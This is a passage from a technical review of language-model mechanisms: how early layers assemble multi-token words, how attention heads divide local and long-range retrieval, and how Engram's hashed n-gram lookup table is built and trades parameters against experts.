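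Three of the 32 heads in layer 1 accounted for most of the attention effect, together closing 39 percent of the gap. They write a weak signal whose direction depends on the first piece, and its average cosine similarity to the embedding of the full word is only 0.05. The feed-forward block combines this signal with the last piece to build the word. When Busigin and Pinter set the block's output to zero, the similarity of working splits fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the block in layer 0 did comparable damage, but removing any one block after layer 3 made almost no difference.

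They also multiplied the feed-forward output by factors from 0 to 4 and saw the similarity rise and fall smoothly. They conclude that the block computes the word continuously rather than looking it up as a discrete entry. That conclusion seems too strong, because scaling a stored vector that the block had looked up would also change the similarity smoothly. The test mostly shows how later layers respond to the block's output. A better test would vary the block's input.

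Longer words take more layers to assemble, but not in proportion to their length. Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that differed only in the first piece, such as "part-ic-ipa-tion" and "ant-ic-ipa-tion", and patched the whole vector at the last piece after each layer. In Llama 2 7B, the patch closed more than 80 percent of the gap by layer 2 for words of two pieces, by layer 5 for three and by layer 6 for six. The middle pieces relay information about the first piece, each during a window of two or three layers that starts about one layer later with each position. Corrupting all the middle positions at layer 2 lowered the similarity by 9 percent in three-piece words and by 21 percent in five-piece words. Because several relays work in parallel, each piece after the third adds less than one layer.

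The early vectors also predict whether a split will work. Busigin and Pinter averaged the layer 2 vectors of the best fifth of splits, subtracted the average for the worst fifth, and scored new words by how far their vectors lay along the resulting direction. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure (guessing gives 0.5). For Llama 2 7B it was 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across all twelve models in the study, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences. These figures leave out the middle 60 percent of words, which are the hardest to classify. They are also correlational, so they don't show that the model uses this early information about the outcome.

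A more serious limit is that every word in the study has a single-token form. Rare words and names usually don't, and a lookup table should matter most for them. The same two steps may well assemble "New York City", but this method cannot test whether they do.

### Why some models take longer

All twelve models, from eight families, showed the same division of labour between attention and feed-forward blocks, but they differed greatly in how many layers the assembly took. The models fell into groups by positional encoding, the way a model represents token order. The five with learned absolute positions, from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. A head has to derive from these vectors that position 57 comes just after position 56. The six models with rotary encoding, including Llama 2 and Gemma 2, rotate queries and keys by angles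 that depend on position, so the attention score depends directly on the distance between two tokens.

For two-piece words, the rotary models closed 80 percent of the gap by layers 1 to 3, and the models with learned positions by layers 5 to 10. BLOOM, which subtracts a penalty that grows with distance from attention scores, reached 80 percent at layer 5. Size made little difference, since Pythia 410M and Pythia 6.9B both reached 80 percent at layer 3, although the second has about 17 times as many parameters. GPT-J 6B and OPT 6.7B are similar in size and use the same tokenizer and vector width, but GPT-J, with rotary encoding, reached 80 percent at layer 1, and OPT, with learned positions, at layer 10.

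Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a rotary model can pick out the previous token in one step, while the other models have to reconstruct the distance over several layers. They call this explanation untested. Patching shows causally where each model assembles words, but the link with positional encoding is a correlation across twelve models that also differ in training data and other details. Training the same model twice, changing only the positional encoding, would test the link directly.

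Busigin and Pinter report that detokenization concentrates in the first 6 to 30 percent of layers, but this range fits words split into two pieces better than longer ones. For four-piece words, all five models with learned position embeddings needed more than a third of their layers, and BLOOM took until layer 17 of 30. The six models with rotary position embeddings took until layer 5 or 6.

### What weights and neurons add

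Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, published in January 2025, examined the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 mainly through its weights, without choosing any input text. The input at position $i$ is a token embedding $e_i$ plus a position embedding $p_i$. Leaving aside normalisation and bias terms, which their analysis includes, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ splits into four parts:

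$$(e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top = e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top$$

The first part depends only on which two tokens are involved. In head 7, when the current token is "iens", it ranks " sap" and "Al" highest among all 50,257 tokens, which gives "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", it ranks " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" highest. Averaged over the vocabulary, this ranking separated pairs that are frequent in web text from the rest with an AUROC of 0.88. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Head 7 therefore favours tokens that are close by and likely to form a word or name with the current token, and in real text it attended mostly to the nearest tokens.

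Weights show what a head would favour, but not how much the model depends on it. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, Busigin and Pinter closed only 2 percent of the gap by replacing the entire vector at the last piece after layer 1. Both models are larger than the one Kamoda and colleagues studied, but the contrast suggests that attention can find the right piece long before the model has assembled the word. The weights also don't show how the model switches this mechanism off at single-token words, which have no other piece to attend to.

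An earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), searched Pythia models for neurons that detect 21 compound terms, such as "social security", and ignore the same words apart. Many neurons seemed almost perfect at this, but on a larger body of text they also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three "social security" neurons separated the term from nearly everything else, because each neuron had different additional triggers. Sharing neurons in this way suits n-grams well because only one n-gram of a given length can end at any position, so two of them never have to be active there at once.

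Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found more specialised neurons in Meta's OPT models. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 neurons that each fired for only one to five particular tokens, usually variants of the same word. These detectors were in the first half of the network, and each layer mostly detected tokens that earlier layers had not. Detectors for two- and three-token sequences showed a similar pattern. More than 80 percent of the token detectors also wrote a vector pointing away from the token that triggered them, which may partly explain why the probes of Feucht and colleagues lose the current token.

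Neither study removed its n-gram neurons to test whether the model still recognised the phrases, so the evidence from both is correlational. Gurnee and colleagues did remove some neurons that respond to context rather than to particular phrases. Removing one that responds to French text raised the model's loss on French.

### Does assembly use up scarce capacity?

Cheng and colleagues' argument also requires that assembling words and names take up neurons, heads or layers that the model would otherwise use better.

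OPT, at least, does not seem to be short of neurons. Voita and colleagues ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through the models, and in some early layers of the largest one, more than 70 percent of neurons never fired. Some of these may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample, but a layer with so many inactive neurons is hardly full. This may not hold for other designs, since every neuron fired at least once in the 350-million-parameter OPT model, which applies normalisation at a different point. The Pythia neurons that each respond to many phrases could reflect a shortage of neurons, or simply an efficient way to store n-grams.

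Heads don't look scarce in Llama 2 7B either. Three of the model's 1,024 heads, all in one layer, carried most of the attention effect for two-piece words. Longer words and names may well need more, but the other 29 heads in that layer were free to do different work at the same time. Layer 1 attention also carries information between ordinary words, though it is much more important for assembling split ones. When Busigin and Pinter applied their attention patch to pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed 6 percent of the gap, compared with 51 percent for split words on the same measure.

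Depth is more plausibly scarce, because steps that need the finished name can't run until it has been assembled. But assembly takes only a few layers in rotary models. It takes two to six layers for the split words in Llama 2 7B, and six layers, or 15 percent of the model's depth, for "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna. Meanwhile, the model can do other work at the same position and elsewhere in the text. A table near the input could therefore save a few layers, but only for steps that depend on the name. It might save more in models with learned absolute positions, where assembly takes longer.

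How much a table could save also depends on whether early assembly gives the same result in every context. It nearly does for ordinary words. At the depth where assembly finishes, the direction that Busigin and Pinter fitted on isolated words worked about equally well on words in sentences, with a median difference of 0.004 in AUROC across the twelve models. It worked less well in deeper layers, where more context had reached the word. Names may behave differently. "Michael Jackson" usually means the singer, but in an article about beer it may mean the British beer critic, and if a table replaced early assembly, later layers would still have to resolve which one is meant. Ghandeharioun and colleagues gave the model each name without surrounding text, so their experiments cannot show when a model resolves this.

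Kaplan and colleagues came closest to replacing assembly with a stored result. They took the vectors that Llama 2 7B had assembled for multi-token words, converted them into new input and output embeddings, and let the model treat each word as a single token. They trained only a small correction to the new embeddings. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted 51.9 percent of tokens correctly, down from 52.2 percent before the change. When they instead gave each word the average of its pieces' embeddings, accuracy was 47.3 percent. A stored vector can therefore replace the assembled one with little loss of accuracy. This is causal evidence, since the model no longer received the pieces. Accuracy did not rise, but Kaplan and colleagues had frozen the rest of the model, so it could not learn another use for the layers no longer needed for assembly.

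## Surveys of attention heads: which look nearby and which reach far

In Llama 2 7B, three of the 1,024 attention heads accounted for most of attention's contribution to joining words split into two tokens. If many of the other heads also mainly gather nearby tokens, a lookup table might take over work from far more than three. To find out how many do, researchers have recorded where each head's attention goes and sometimes switched heads off.

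### Does locality fall with depth?

Lad and colleagues predicted that early layers would attend more to nearby tokens if those layers assemble words and names. They found that the early layers of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models do attend more to the previous five tokens than later layers do.

A newer survey gives a flatter picture. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, recorded all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from four novels. Oskin first set aside the attention that went to sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of the text, that receive large weights although they hold nothing relevant. Sinks took 60 percent of all attention. The rest went to these targets:

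| Target | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Repeats of the current token, sentence starts, numbers, brackets and the like | 11.7% |

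The share of this attention that stayed within 64 tokens hardly changed with depth, ranging from 48 to 57 percent across the groups of layers. Distant content words got 18 to 19 percent. "Distant" could mean as little as 65 tokens away, and the passages were only 2,048 tokens long.

Both results can be right. A head that shifted its attention from the previous token to one 40 tokens back would look less local by Lad and colleagues' measure but not in Oskin's pooled figure. Lad and colleagues also counted sinks in the total, so a layer that sent more weight to the first token would look less local even if the rest of its attention stayed the same. In Mistral-7B, sinks would work against their finding because they take the most attention in early layers, peaking at 84 percent at layer 2, though the older models may differ.

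Attention sinks can badly distort measurements of how far back attention reaches. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, averaged the attention paid at fixed distances. In GPT-2, it fell by 76 percent between 5 and 20 tokens back. But in Llama 3.2 1B, attention at 100 tokens back was more than three times its value at 5 tokens, because some of the sampled positions lay exactly 100 tokens after the sink at the start of the text.

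How attention changes with depth also varies between models. Dangal and Shakya measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. In OPT 1.3B the spread narrowed steadily towards the last layers, while in Llama 3.2 1B it narrowed and widened again more than once. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the outputs of heads instead of their weights, using 128-token texts, and by that measure the middle layers were the most short-range.

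There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the first two layers contain heads specialised for the previous token. Busigin and Pinter found the heads that join word pieces in these layers, and Oskin found similar heads by tracing weights. Oskin examined 248 heads that match on information other heads have written into their keys. For 167 of them, the strongest source of that information was a head in layer 0 or 1. Those source heads gave 49 percent of their attention to the previous token, compared with 2 percent for heads in general. Oskin inferred the connection from the weights and did not test it by removing heads.

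### Heads that retrieve from far back

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads behind success on needle tests. They ran about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. While the model generates its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head gives its largest weight to that same token inside the needle. With $k$ as the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ as the set credited to head $h$,

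$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Wu and colleagues scored each head by the share of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine of ten tokens scored 0.9. They averaged the scores over all tests and counted any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head. In every model, across four families, 3 to 6 percent of heads passed and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Some retrieval heads were active whatever the needle was, including 12 in a long-context Llama 2 7B and 36 in a long-context Yi 6B. Weaker heads responded only to certain tokens. If the needle included "eating a sandwich in Dolores Park", one head might copy the words about the sandwich and another the words about the park.

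They then masked heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. With about 50 masked, or 5 percent of the total, every model they tested scored below 50 on the needle test, while masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. The models gave incomplete answers once the strongest heads were masked, and invented answers after further masking. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral 7B's score by up to 23 percent, while masking random heads made no significant difference. This is good causal evidence that a small group of heads performs literal retrieval.

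Oskin's survey picked out 16 heads whose attention to an earlier occurrence of the current token best helped to predict the next one. Thirteen of them were picked on both halves of the novels, and all thirteen were in layers 15 to 22 of 32. When a model successfully retrieved a distant needle, its attention to the needle peaked at layer 15. Weaker long-range attention was more widespread. Distant content words were the largest single target for 490 of the 1,024 heads, and every layer contained some of these heads. *Neural Attention Search Linear*, a 2026 paper on a model that learns where to use full attention and where to use a kind that needs less compute, reports that the model used full attention mostly in intermediate and deeper layers.

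The 13 heads also depend on local information. Oskin compared each head's attention to tokens that followed a match with its average attention at the same distance. Averaged over all heads, the ratio was 1.7 after a one-token match and 3.8 after a two-token match. The ratio was higher for longer matches in all 13 heads, and in one it rose from 21 to 176. A head can attend this way only if its keys hold information about preceding tokens, as in the induction circuit.

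Literal wording matters at long range. In another of Oskin's tests, the text contained a planted item and three decoys in the same format. When the question used the item's own key word, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten from 32,000 tokens back. When the question described the item without sharing a content word, models did as well from 1,000 tokens back, but at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens they succeeded in only 0 to 16 percent of cases, including Llama 3.1 70B. The copying score of Wu and colleagues can't detect retrieval by meaning. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) therefore suggests that the score may miss some important heads. *DySCO* (2026) uses that paper's alternative, which selects heads by how much attention they send from a question to the relevant text.

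### One head, several roles

A retrieval score averaged over hundreds of tests doesn't show which heads retrieve at each step. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the criterion to each generated token separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads retrieved at any one step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at some point. Masking the heads that were retrieving at a given step reduced needle accuracy much more than masking the same number of heads with the highest average scores.

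Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses much of the activity. They compared the heads active at a step with the 20 that had the best average scores, and measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set. The overlap was 0.35, but it could not have exceeded 0.65 because only 13 heads were active at a step. An overlap of 0.35 means that roughly eight or nine of those 13 were on the fixed list. Wu and colleagues also found that 25 to 52 percent of heads copied occasionally, with scores between 0 and 0.1. These results suggest that a core group of heads does much of the retrieval, joined by different heads at different steps. The masking comparison was also somewhat uneven, since the heads masked at each step were by definition the ones then attending to the answer.

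When Lin and colleagues masked five or more of the active heads, about five to seven other heads from the fixed list, which had not been retrieving, began to do so. These heads only partly compensated for the masked ones, and accuracy still fell to zero by the time 20 were masked.

Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, sorted heads into local and long-context ones, again separately for each token. They counted a head as local at a given token if

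$$\frac{\sum_{j \in \text{near}} e^{s_j}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}} \;\ge\; \tau,$$

where $s_j$ is its attention score for position $j$, "near" means the first 16 tokens of the text and the latest 112, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.6. Some heads were local more than 95 percent of the time, and others less than half the time. A third group switched according to the token.

They then restricted local heads to the near set and tested the models again. They could restrict up to 60 percent of heads without loss on long-context tests when each head had one permanent label, and up to 90 percent when they chose anew for each token. Many heads therefore need distant text for some tokens but not for most. When the question was unrelated to the accompanying long text ("Can you describe LLMs in a few sentences?"), almost all heads outside the first layer became local. On tasks that needed the text, long-context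 heads appeared in all layers.

This weakens the idea that local work keeps heads from long-range work, because a switching head already does both. The heads that are nearly always local are better candidates for being freed from local work. But Donhauser and colleagues count the first 16 tokens, where the attention sinks are, as near, so a "local" head may be gathering information from the last few tokens or doing nothing. The number of local heads is therefore an upper limit on how many do local work. They also describe applying the restriction while the model generates the answer, after it has processed the prompt with full attention, so the result gives little evidence about which heads the model needs while it processes the prompt.

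In one case, Qwen2 7B gained more than 15 points on RULER at 16,000 tokens when the method cut off 85 percent of its heads from distant text, choosing the heads separately for each token. The model's starting score was very low, so the gain may be specific to models that perform poorly at that length. Still, the weights were frozen, so no head learned a new function. The restricted heads had probably been bringing in irrelevant text, which suggests that reducing interference can be enough to raise long-context scores.

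### Retrieval at some distances and not others

The labels "local" and "long-context" are also too coarse to describe a single head. In *Distance-KV*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid codes and phrases at controlled distances in a long text and tested every head of Llama 3.1 8B. They credited a head with retrieving an answer token if the token's source was among the five positions the head attended to most. One head in layer 2 retrieved better at short distances, one in layer 21 retrieved better at long distances, and others did best at distances in between.

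One method reduces the memory that attention needs by learning which parts of the context each head should retain. It keeps the first 128 tokens and the latest 1,024, and divides the rest into blocks of 128 by distance from the end. The model's weights stay frozen, and together the heads may retain only 20 percent of all head-and-block combinations. Under this limit, 62.5 percent of heads in Llama 2 7B, 70.2 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 77.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B retained blocks at some distances and dropped those at others.

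To test whether the distances mattered, they changed the learned pattern for Llama 3.1 8B and measured RULER scores at 128,000 tokens, with the same amount of memory each time:

| What the pattern specifies | Average RULER score |
|---|---|
| Chosen distances for each head | 63.7 |
| The same number of blocks per head, with distances shuffled | 54.7 |
| All distances or none for each head | 44.5 |
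| The same distances for all heads in a layer | 12.7 |

Shuffling lowered scores by 9 points on average, and the variable tracking score fell from 61.4 to 33.6. Which distances a head retains clearly matters for these tests. The percentages of selective heads are harder to interpret because the method had to discard four fifths of the combinations. A head may have lost a useful distance because another head was more useful there. With a looser limit, fewer heads might look selective.

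These distances are also much longer than an n-gram. All heads kept the latest 1,024 tokens, so the experiment could not distinguish a head that gathers the last three tokens from one that attends 800 tokens back. It does show that different heads do different parts of the long-range work, so a freed head might help at some distances but not at others.

### Switching off the most local heads

In most current models, which heads become local depends on training. ALiBi, the distance penalty that BLOOM uses to encode position, makes some heads more local by design, giving each head its own rate of penalty, called its slope. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, trained small ALiBi models with 148 million parameters, 30 layers and nine heads per layer. The steepest penalty reduces attention to exactly zero beyond roughly 124 tokens. The flattest, on the ninth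 head, does so only beyond roughly 22,000, so that head could in principle attend across the whole 2,048-token training context.

They then disabled the head with a given slope in all 30 layers at once. The retrieval columns below give the area under the accuracy-versus-distance curve for distances within the training context, where 1 is perfect. The passkey test repeats a password twice before filler text, and the needle tests hide codes in real documents. All figures are averages over five training runs.

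| Disabled head | Passkey | One needle | Several needles | Language benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 53.9 |
| Most local | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 40.8 |
| Middle | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 51.1 |
| Second most global | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.7 |
| Most global | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 51.3 |
| Two most global | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 47.1 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that retrieval needs both very local and very global heads. The evidence is clearer for the global ones. Disabling the second most global head lowered scores on the language benchmarks by about 4 points but almost eliminated retrieval. Disabling the most local head lowered those scores by 13 points, more than any other change, so the model may have failed at retrieval because it could no longer process text properly.

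Either way, the result does not suggest that local heads interfere with retrieval. A lookup table that replaces a local head therefore has to supply what the head supplied. The ablation removed the local head's output without replacing it or letting the other heads adapt.

In a second experiment, Schröder and colleagues let the models adapt by training them from scratch with only flat slopes, so that every head could attend at least 2,048 tokens back. Passkey scores rose from 0.80 to 0.98, but needle scores fell from 0.65 to 0.46 with one needle and from 0.36 to 0.23 with several. Allowing every head to reach far therefore did not make the models better at searching real documents. But these models still had to do all their local work, with heads less suited to it, whereas a lookup table would have removed part of that work.

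### Heads that park their attention

A head must distribute all its attention weight even when no token is useful, and in that case many heads put most of it on a sink. The value vector at a sink is typically close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream and is in effect switched off. In two layers that Oskin tested, spreading the weight from the sinks evenly over the latest 64 tokens did more harm than removing the head.

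Oskin found that an average of 60 percent of attention went to sinks, but most heads were still at work on most tokens. The study counted a head as switched off when at least 90 percent of its weight was on sinks. By that measure, the median head was off for only 3.8 percent of tokens, and a quarter of heads were off for more than 22.6 percent. If many heads were switched off, attention might not be scarce and freeing a few more would add little, but the 60 percent average does not show that many are.

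*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of finding inactive heads in 14 models. The researchers set the outputs of the heads identified as inactive to zero, choosing the heads anew for each input. On average, they could remove 12 percent of heads while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1 percent of the original. In Llama 3.1 8B they could remove 17 percent, or about 175 heads. The best sign of an inactive head was usually a small output compared with other heads in its layer. Attention to the first token was less reliable and identified fewer than 5 percent of heads. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time in three models and found that removing those with the most attention on the first token had little effect on MMLU accuracy,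 especially in deeper layers.

MMLU questions are short, so a head that searches long texts would appear inactive on them. Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads in Mistral 7B and found little effect on MMLU when the model answered directly, though the same heads were essential for needle tests. They also found that when a model failed to find a needle and invented an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token. A head that attends mostly to the first token may therefore be a retrieval head that has found no match.

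Other evidence shows that idleness depends on the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on Llama 2 7B in which removing a head could matter for GitHub code but not for Wikipedia articles, or the reverse. In their own data, the heads that seemed idle, judged by their attention to the first token, were in late layers of one OLMo 2 model on MMLU and in early layers on a test of physical common sense. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that, in models that process sound and video, removing heads with similar amounts of attention on sinks had opposite effects on performance.

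Idle heads are evidence that a model has enough attention heads at any given moment. They are weaker evidence that it has enough heads overall, because an idle head's matrices may encode a skill the model needs for other texts. To show that a head is unnecessary, an experimenter would have to remove it for all inputs, including long ones, and find no loss in performance. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed a different set of heads for each input, so their 12 percent figure does not mean that 12 percent of heads are never used.

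### Would a relieved head reach further?

Surveys of attention heads can show that heads specialise: some almost always attend to nearby tokens, a few percent do most of the literal retrieval, and many behave differently depending on the input. But these surveys describe how heads came to divide the work they had to do during training, so they can't show what the local heads would have learned if something else had done the local work.

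Even the amount of attention is an uncertain guide to what a head contributes. Dangal and Shakya raised the attention paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent, because these tokens seemed to help models carry context forward. Predictions did not improve consistently in any of the four models, so extra attention to an apparently useful target need not help. The experiment doesn't show that attention is irrelevant, because they boosted function words rather than the relevant facts and verified the increase only at short range.

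There is some evidence that fine-tuning can increase the long-range work heads do. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) describes a small fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B on tasks that require following chains of dependent lines. When a text interleaved two chains, heads in layers 20 to 24 put 3 to 21 percent of their attention on the right chain before fine-tuning and 62 to 89 percent after. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), fine-tuning with relevant documents in the prompt increased later attention to such documents, mainly in middle layers.

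In both cases, the heads reached further because training rewarded it, without a table or any other component first taking over their local work. This suggests that the heads in the original models could have acquired more long-range ability than they had, which counts somewhat against the claim that local lookup was limiting them. However, neither result shows whether the heads lost any local ability, and both concern middle layers, while the clearest previous-token heads are in the first two layers.

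Most further training seems to change little about how heads divide the work. Wu and colleagues found that heads' retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between a model and versions of it that were trained further, even on longer texts, but hardly at all between models from different families. Adding a table to a trained model might therefore leave its old local heads in place, so a fair test has to include the table from the start of training.

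## A controlled training experiment: Engram's lookup table and long-context scores

Cheng and colleagues trained two models of equal size from scratch, one with Engram and one without. They then continued training both on long texts and tested them at 32,768 tokens. This comparison is their main evidence that a lookup table improves long-context performance. How well it supports that claim depends on what Engram adds to a transformer and how they matched the two models.

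### From a phrase to a vector

Suppose the model has reached "City" in "New York City". A tokenizer gives separate IDs to "City", "city", "CITY" and "city" with a space in front. Engram first uses a fixed map to replace these with one ID, ignoring capitals, accents and surrounding spaces. Applied to the whole vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, the map reduces its size by 23 percent. The table loses some useful distinctions, such as that between "US" and "us", but the rest of the model still receives the original tokens.

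Engram then takes the two runs of merged tokens that end at the current position, "york city" and "new york city". There are far too many possible triples to give each its own row, so Engram computes row numbers with hash functions, which are fixed arithmetic recipes. For a run of $n$ tokens ending at position $t$, hash number $k$ gives

$$z_{t,n,k} = \varphi_{n,k}(x'_{t-n+1}, \dots, x'_t), \qquad e_{t,n,k} = E_{n,k}[z_{t,n,k}],$$

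where $x'$ are the merged IDs and $E_{n,k}$ is a table of learned vectors.

Google's *Source code for maxtext.layers.engram*, a commented reimplementation, multiplies each ID by a fixed odd number. It combines the products with XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ. The row number is the remainder when the result is divided by the number of rows. Suppose "new", "york" and "city" have the IDs 12, 7 and 25, and the multipliers are 5 for the current token, 3 for the one before and 11 for the one before that. For "york city", 25 × 5 = 125 and 7 × 3 = 21, and 125 XOR 21 is 104. This selects row 2 in a table of 17 rows and row 9 in a table of 19. For "new york city", 12 × 11 = 132, and 104 XOR 132 is 236, which selects row 6 in a table of 23 rows and row 4 in a table of 29.

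The 27-billion-parameter model uses eight hashes for pairs and eight for triples, so each position retrieves sixteen rows. Each hash has its own table of about 2.26 million rows, with 80 numbers per row, so many unrelated phrases share a row. But each table has a different prime number of rows, so two phrases that share a row in one table rarely share rows in the others. Together, the sixteen rows still largely identify the phrase. Sharing does not seem to be a serious weakness. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) gave the most frequent n-grams their own rows and found no consistent improvement in validation loss, the loss on text held back from training.

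Engram joins the sixteen rows end to end into one vector $e_t$ of 1,280 numbers. This vector is the same whenever the same three tokens occur, whether "New York City" means the place or, in a match report, the football club. The next step therefore compares it with the context:

$$k_t = W_K e_t, \qquad v_t = W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h_t)^\top\, \text{RMSNorm}(k_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

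Here $h_t$ is the residual stream at "City", $d$ is its length (2,560), and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. RMSNorm rescales a vector so that its squared entries average one, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate $\alpha_t$ multiplies $v_t$. It is near 1 when the stored vector fits the context and near 0 when they conflict.

This formula makes the gate nearly an on/off switch. Ignoring the learned scales inside RMSNorm, a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the two vectors gives a gate of 0.99, and a similarity of −0.1 gives 0.01. Google's version takes a square root of the score's magnitude before applying $\sigma$, which changes these gate values to about 0.90 and 0.10. The published formula omits this step.

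In either version the gate is a single number, so it can weaken everything stored about "New York City" but can't keep the football club while suppressing the place. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection, using "the bank" as its example, and proposes a table whose components each have their own gate.

A short convolution then mixes in the gated vectors from three earlier positions. With $\tilde v_t = \alpha_t v_t$, the module's output is

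$$y_t = \tilde v_t + \text{SiLU}\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{3} c_j \odot \text{RMSNorm}(\tilde v_{t-3j})\Big),$$

where the $c_j$ are learned weights that start at zero, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\text{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$. The positions are three apart because each vector already covers up to three tokens. Together they cover the last twelve.

Finally, Engram adds $y_t$ to the residual stream just before the layer's attention heads. It does this at layers 2 and 15 of 30, with a separate set of tables for each. From layer 2 onwards, the queries and keys at "City" can therefore contain information about "New York" without any attention head having moved it there. With this information, an induction head can find its match in one step instead of two.

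Engram is more than a static table, because its gate depends on the context and its convolution moves information between positions, as previous-token heads do. Cheng and colleagues tested the parts in a 12-layer model with 3 billion parameters and an added table of 1.6 billion. Removing the convolution raised the loss only marginally, but removing either the gate or the merging of tokens raised it much more.

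Unlike most transformers, DeepSeek's models have a residual stream with four parallel branches, and Engram normally computes a separate gate for each. Replacing these with a single gate was also among the most harmful changes, so results from this design may not carry over fully to a standard transformer.

Tests on the same small model show why Engram has a module at layer 2. With all the memory in one module, placing it at layer 2 gave the lowest loss, 1.770, compared with 1.808 without a table. At layer 1, no attention has run yet, so the gate has no context to use, while at deeper layers, earlier layers have already done much of the local processing. Splitting the memory between layers 2 and 6 lowered the loss slightly, to 1.768. This preference for early layers may be specific to the design, since *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) found no consistently best depth in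 a similar test with a fixed parameter budget.

Because the row numbers depend only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows from its main memory while the chip calculates layer 1. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way reduced the number of tokens processed per second by at most 2.8 percent.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A table makes a model larger, and larger models usually predict better. Cheng and colleagues therefore took the table's parameters from the experts of an MoE model. Let $P_{\text{tot}}$ be the total number of parameters and $P_{\text{act}}$ the number the model uses for one token. The remainder, $P_{\text{sparse}} = P_{\text{tot}} - P_{\text{act}}$, adds storage without adding computation. They gave a fraction $\rho$ of it to experts and the rest to the table:

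$$P_{\text{experts}} = \rho\, P_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad P_{\text{table}} = (1-\rho)\, P_{\text{sparse}}.$$

The researchers held both totals fixed while varying $\rho$ at two scales. The smaller models had 5.7 billion parameters, with 568 million active per token, and 106 experts when there was no lookup table. The larger models had 9.9 billion parameters, with 993 million active per token, and 99 experts without a table.

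At both scales, the loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters. In the larger models, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109, which raises the probability of the right token by about 1.4 percent on average. The loss rose again with larger tables, but models with only 43 or 46 experts still did about as well as those with the full number.

*Lngram* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar optimum for a table indexed by codes computed from the residual stream instead of by tokens. Of the table shares tested (15, 25 and 35 percent), 25 percent gave the best average on four benchmarks. The differences were under one percentage point, so they only weakly support that exact share.

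The allocation experiment is good evidence that a lookup table can do some of what experts do more efficiently. Experts are feed-forward blocks, and small-model theory suggests that a table would take over work from these blocks before other parts of a transformer. The experiment is less informative about attention, because all the models had the same attention layers and the experiment measured ordinary loss, which a model could lower without changing how its attention heads divide their work.

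In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues kept the rest of the model fixed and enlarged the table up to about 13 billion parameters. The loss kept falling along a power law, so multiplying the table's size by a given factor brought a predictable improvement. A larger table therefore still helped when it did not replace experts, and the optimum of 20 to 25 percent arises because giving up too many experts hurts the model.

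### The 27-billion-parameter comparison

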